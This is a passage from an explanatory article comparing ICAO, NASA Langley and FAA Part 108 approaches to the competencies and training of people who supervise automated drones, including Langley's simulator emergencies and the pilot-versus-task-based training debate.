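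Flight path management is the only competency that changes much for a supervisor who cannot steer. One of its seven behaviours is controlling the aircraft when the automation is degraded, using only the relationship between attitude (the angle at which the aircraft flies), speed and thrust. This assumes something close to manual flying, and ICAO qualifies it with "if applicable". The aircraft's software would take over three other behaviours: controlling the aircraft smoothly, staying within its safe limits and holding the desired path.

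The other three remain in some form. A supervisor still has to monitor the automation. Correcting a deviation would mean ordering a hold or a diversion, and choosing a mode of automation would mean selecting from the commands the aircraft accepts. So 77 of the 81 behaviours remain. The count doesn't show how important each behaviour is, or whether people can learn the 77 without ever having flown.

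ICAO already treats manual control of the flight path as a separate competency for aeroplane pilots. Under its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020), instructors who teach only on the ground must demonstrate communication but may not need to demonstrate manual control.

Some of the behaviours resemble an air traffic controller's work more than a pilot's. For example, remote pilots have to choose a handover method that suits the urgency and pass on changes in the status of equipment and airspace. Wisk was asking about much the same mix of pilot and controller work when it asked whether its supervisors should be pilots, controllers or both.

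ICAO also wants remote pilots' training to include threat and error management, a method of noticing hazards and mistakes before they cause harm. Its 2020 procedures give the example of an airline crew that selects the wrong approach in the flight computer. The crew notices in time, but both pilots become absorbed in reprogramming the computer when they should be flying by hand or using a simpler autopilot mode. The aircraft flies through its intended course and descends late. The lesson is that a crew should return the aircraft to a safe state before correcting the mistake.

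A supervisor can learn the same lesson but needs a different safe state, because they cannot fly the aircraft by hand. If a new route turns out to be wrong, the supervisor could order a hold and then find the source of the error. But a hold uses energy, and an aircraft already short of it may be safer continuing to an alternate site. An instructor would therefore have to teach which command gives the supervisor more time in each situation.

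### Competencies without a pass mark

ICAO's list of behaviours often uses words such as "accurately", "effectively" and "timely" without defining them. ICAO deliberately leaves the level of proficiency open. Each training organisation writes its own standards, which the national authority must approve.

The standard trainees must meet can matter as much as the subjects they study. ICAO expects a remote pilot to keep track of energy but does not state how precisely. Suppose one school passes trainees who estimate holding time to within 10%, and another accepts 25%. For an aircraft that can hold for 12 minutes, the first school allows an error of a little over a minute and the second allows three minutes, which was aircraft B's entire margin in the closed-pad example.

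### Taking away the safety pilot at NASA Langley

*Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, describes the training Langley added for its ground operators when it removed the person who could take over by hand. The operators had previously worked under a safety pilot in the field, who watched the drone and could assume control at any moment. In 2023 Langley began flying small drones beyond anybody's sight, so the ground operator became the pilot in command and responsible for the emergencies that the safety pilot used to handle.

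Their subjects came partly from a task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and smaller steps. Researchers interviewed operators and watched them at work. A safety document for the project named 14 activities that the new pilots had to perform competently, including planning the flight path, programming what the drone does in an emergency, monitoring its condition and the surrounding airspace, responding to traffic, and coordinating with the crew.

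Training began with three simulator sessions of up to four hours each. In the first, trainees reviewed the control software, batteries, flight planning and crew communication, then flew a complete mission as a test. The second covered normal flights, including obstacles, data links, approved emergency landing sites and the drone's logic for changing modes. In the third, trainees faced nine emergencies in random order. They then flew live.

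The simulated drone had two automatic systems like those a supervisor would oversee. ICAROUS detected other aircraft and moved the drone out of their way. Safe2Ditch chose an emergency landing site based on the remaining flight time and each site's distance, size and expected reliability. On live flights, it also used a camera to look for movement on the ground and could switch sites at the last moment.

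### Nine emergencies

Three of the emergencies were GPS, motor and battery failures. In the GPS failure, the drone starts to descend by itself, but the wind may carry it towards the edge of its permitted area. The trainee has to follow its position on radar and other sensors, then either let it land or cut the motors so that it falls. In the simulator, the instructor can repeat the scenario and show the outcome of each choice.

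Four more training scenarios involved crewed aircraft. In one, a light aircraft that is not broadcasting its position enters the area and appears only on a separate airspace display, not on the trainee's main screen. The trainee has to notice it and order the drone down to 200 feet until the aircraft has gone. In a second version, the trainee has to use Safe2Ditch to land the drone at the nearest designated remote site.

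In the other two, the drone starts avoiding the traffic by itself, once in open airspace and once close to the boundary of its permitted area. The trainee has to judge whether the manoeuvre is enough. The right response may be to do nothing, as it was for the second Watchkeeper.

The last two scenarios involved lost links. When one link fails, the trainee switches to a backup and orders the drone home. When both fail, the trainee cannot send commands, so the drone returns by itself and avoids another aircraft on the way. The trainee follows the drone on the airspace display and tells others where it is.

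In the course's first live exercise, trainees also demonstrated "manual vehicle control" from the workstation. Revesz and colleagues do not explain what this involved, but elsewhere they use "manual" for an order that sends the drone home, which it then carries out by itself. The trainees may therefore have steered the drone or just given it individual commands. The exercise was a small part of a course that mostly taught people to monitor, decide and communicate.

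### How Langley decided who was competent

Langley set clear standards for some procedures. Trainees had to complete the pre-takeoff checks and program the drone's emergency settings without errors, and the rules required ordering the drone to return after a single link had been down for 15 seconds.

The instructor assessed decisions by judging whether the trainee's actions were clear, confident, concise, correct and timely. All five trainees passed, and none had to repeat a scenario more than once. They were already qualified ground operators, so their results do not show how a beginner would do. Revesz and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on instructors' opinions and call for objective measures such as eye tracking and heart rate monitoring.

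Neither would show whether a trainee chose the right landing site. Safe2Ditch might help, because it scores every site. A trainee could choose a site before seeing the scores and then explain any difference from the top-rated site, which would not always be the right answer.

An examiner could also use an operation's own time limits to define "timely". Langley required its drone to be able to land within two minutes, which allowed for a 30-second buffer, 43 seconds of flight at 30 knots, 22 seconds of fast descent and 25 seconds of slow descent. The drone could fly about 2,200 feet in those 43 seconds, so a landing site had to be within that distance. If the buffer is the only time available for deciding, a trainee who takes 50 seconds to choose a site 2,200 feet away misses the limit by 20 seconds.

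The instructors learned most from asking trainees to explain each step and the reason for it. Some trainees who flew often were overconfident. They rushed and skipped steps, and their explanations showed a shallow or mistaken understanding of some systems. A test that only checked whether they pressed the right buttons might have missed this. Less experienced trainees tended to respond late and say little to the crew, but they improved as they came to understand the procedures.

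Trainees also forgot some of the material when sessions were two or three weeks apart, and instructors had to reteach it. Volz's students showed a similar early loss. Revesz and colleagues did not measure how much their trainees forgot, and people forget newly taught material faster than long-practised skills. But these trainees were learning to oversee automated aircraft, so the observation is more directly relevant than most research on airline pilots.

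### The lists side by side

The table groups items from the three lists under the four competencies a supervisor needs. The Part 108 column shows what the FAA expects of operators and their staff, according to the agency's summary.

| | Part 108 proposal | ICAO | NASA Langley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Intervene if necessary; identify and reduce hazards | Manage risks; depart from procedures when safety requires it | Weigh harm to people, property and the aircraft |
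| Systems knowledge | Staff "properly trained and knowledgeable" | Monitor the automation; assess the effects of degraded equipment | Flight modes, batteries, data links, traffic-avoidance and emergency-landing software |
| Airspace awareness | Airspace and flight restrictions along the route | Traffic, weather, airspace layout and the aircraft's future path | Traffic displays, boundaries, obstacles, local air traffic control procedures |
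| Contingency decision-making | Procedures for lost communications | Plan for likely threats; create a solution when no procedure exists | Nine simulated emergencies |
| Standard of performance | None stated for individuals | Set by the training organisation and approved by the authority | Fixed for some procedures; instructor's opinion for decisions |

The FAA, ICAO and NASA Langley differ most on systems knowledge. Langley could be specific because it taught people about one drone and its software, while ICAO and the FAA have to cover many designs. A Watchkeeper crew could not learn from a general list what two particular fault codes mean, but the list could require the manufacturer to explain every warning the crew may see, including warnings that appear together.

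None of the three sets a measurable standard for judgement, partly because good judgement is hard to measure. But an examiner could at least record which options a trainee considered and whether the trainee knew how long each would remain available.

### The case for a list based on piloting

Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association strongly oppose the Part 108 proposal, partly because it sets lighter training requirements for drone operators. They also object that drones would sometimes have right of way over crewed aircraft.

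The two objections are connected. Ryan explains that some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. A pilot can hardly give way to a small drone without seeing it, and people who have flown light aircraft know how hard it is to spot even another aeroplane. A flight coordinator without that experience might assume that the other pilot has seen the drone and will turn.

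A second argument is that pilot training reflects decades of accidents, including kinds a new drone company has not yet encountered. A company that writes its own course can also pass on its own mistakes, and an outside list of competencies makes that less likely.

At least one drone operator, DroneUp, opposes removing the remote pilot role, arguing that safety depends on proven roles and clear accountability. If the FAA does remove it, DroneUp wants flight coordinators' training to match an existing federal rule, section 135.619(f), which covers ground staff who support air ambulance helicopters but do not fly them. Coordinators would then get thorough training in fixed subjects without having to learn to fly.

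### The case for a list based on the supervisor's tasks

The opposing argument is that training should match the work the supervisor will do. Learning to land by hand takes training time away from handling lost links or handing over an aircraft in trouble. A pilot may also bring habits that do not suit the job, such as expecting to take control when the automation does something odd.

Drone U's *Part 108*, from a company that trains drone pilots, recommends credentials for each role instead of individual pilot certificates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FAA to define responsibilities more precisely, so that the rules apply only to people whose work directly affects the safety and navigation of each flight. A task-based list of competencies needs that precision, because what a flight coordinator must know depends on what the coordinator does.

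Where a drone has manual controls, somebody has to be able to use them. Defenders of piloting can argue that drones are less autonomous than the FAA assumes. Aloft, another company that commented on the proposal, told the agency that most flights beyond sight still combine automation with human control. Even Drone U wants pilots or supervisors to be able to override the automation by hand when conditions deteriorate. But if nobody can steer an aircraft, these points are reasons to change its design rather than to require piloting skills.

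Supporters of task-based lists can answer the point about accidents by teaching supervisors the relevant knowledge without teaching them to fly. Langley's exercise with the light aircraft that does not broadcast its position teaches a flight coordinator not to rely on one screen or on the other pilot. Dispatchers already learn about weather and aerodynamics without flying. A pilot might respond that people properly understand such things only after experiencing them in the air, and none of the three lists can settle whether that is true.

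Task analysis can capture only what operators do under observation or remember to mention in interviews. The inventory by Lubold and colleagues, for example, has little about decisions because it is based on one uneventful flight. Langley also included emergencies, but Revesz and colleagues still want more scenarios, including rare and complex ones. ICAO has an advantage here because it expects remote pilots to create a solution when no procedure exists, but its list does not explain how to teach or test this.

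The two approaches overlap in content more than the dispute suggests. ICAO's list, written for pilots, and Langley's, drawn largely from the tasks of ground operators, both cover traffic, weather, energy, communication and equipment failures. For the remaining subjects, a practical test is whether a supervisor who lacked the knowledge might give the wrong command. By this test, a supervisor does not need to know how to recover from a stall by hand, but does need to know that a winged aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly, because that is why it cannot stop and wait above a blocked runway.
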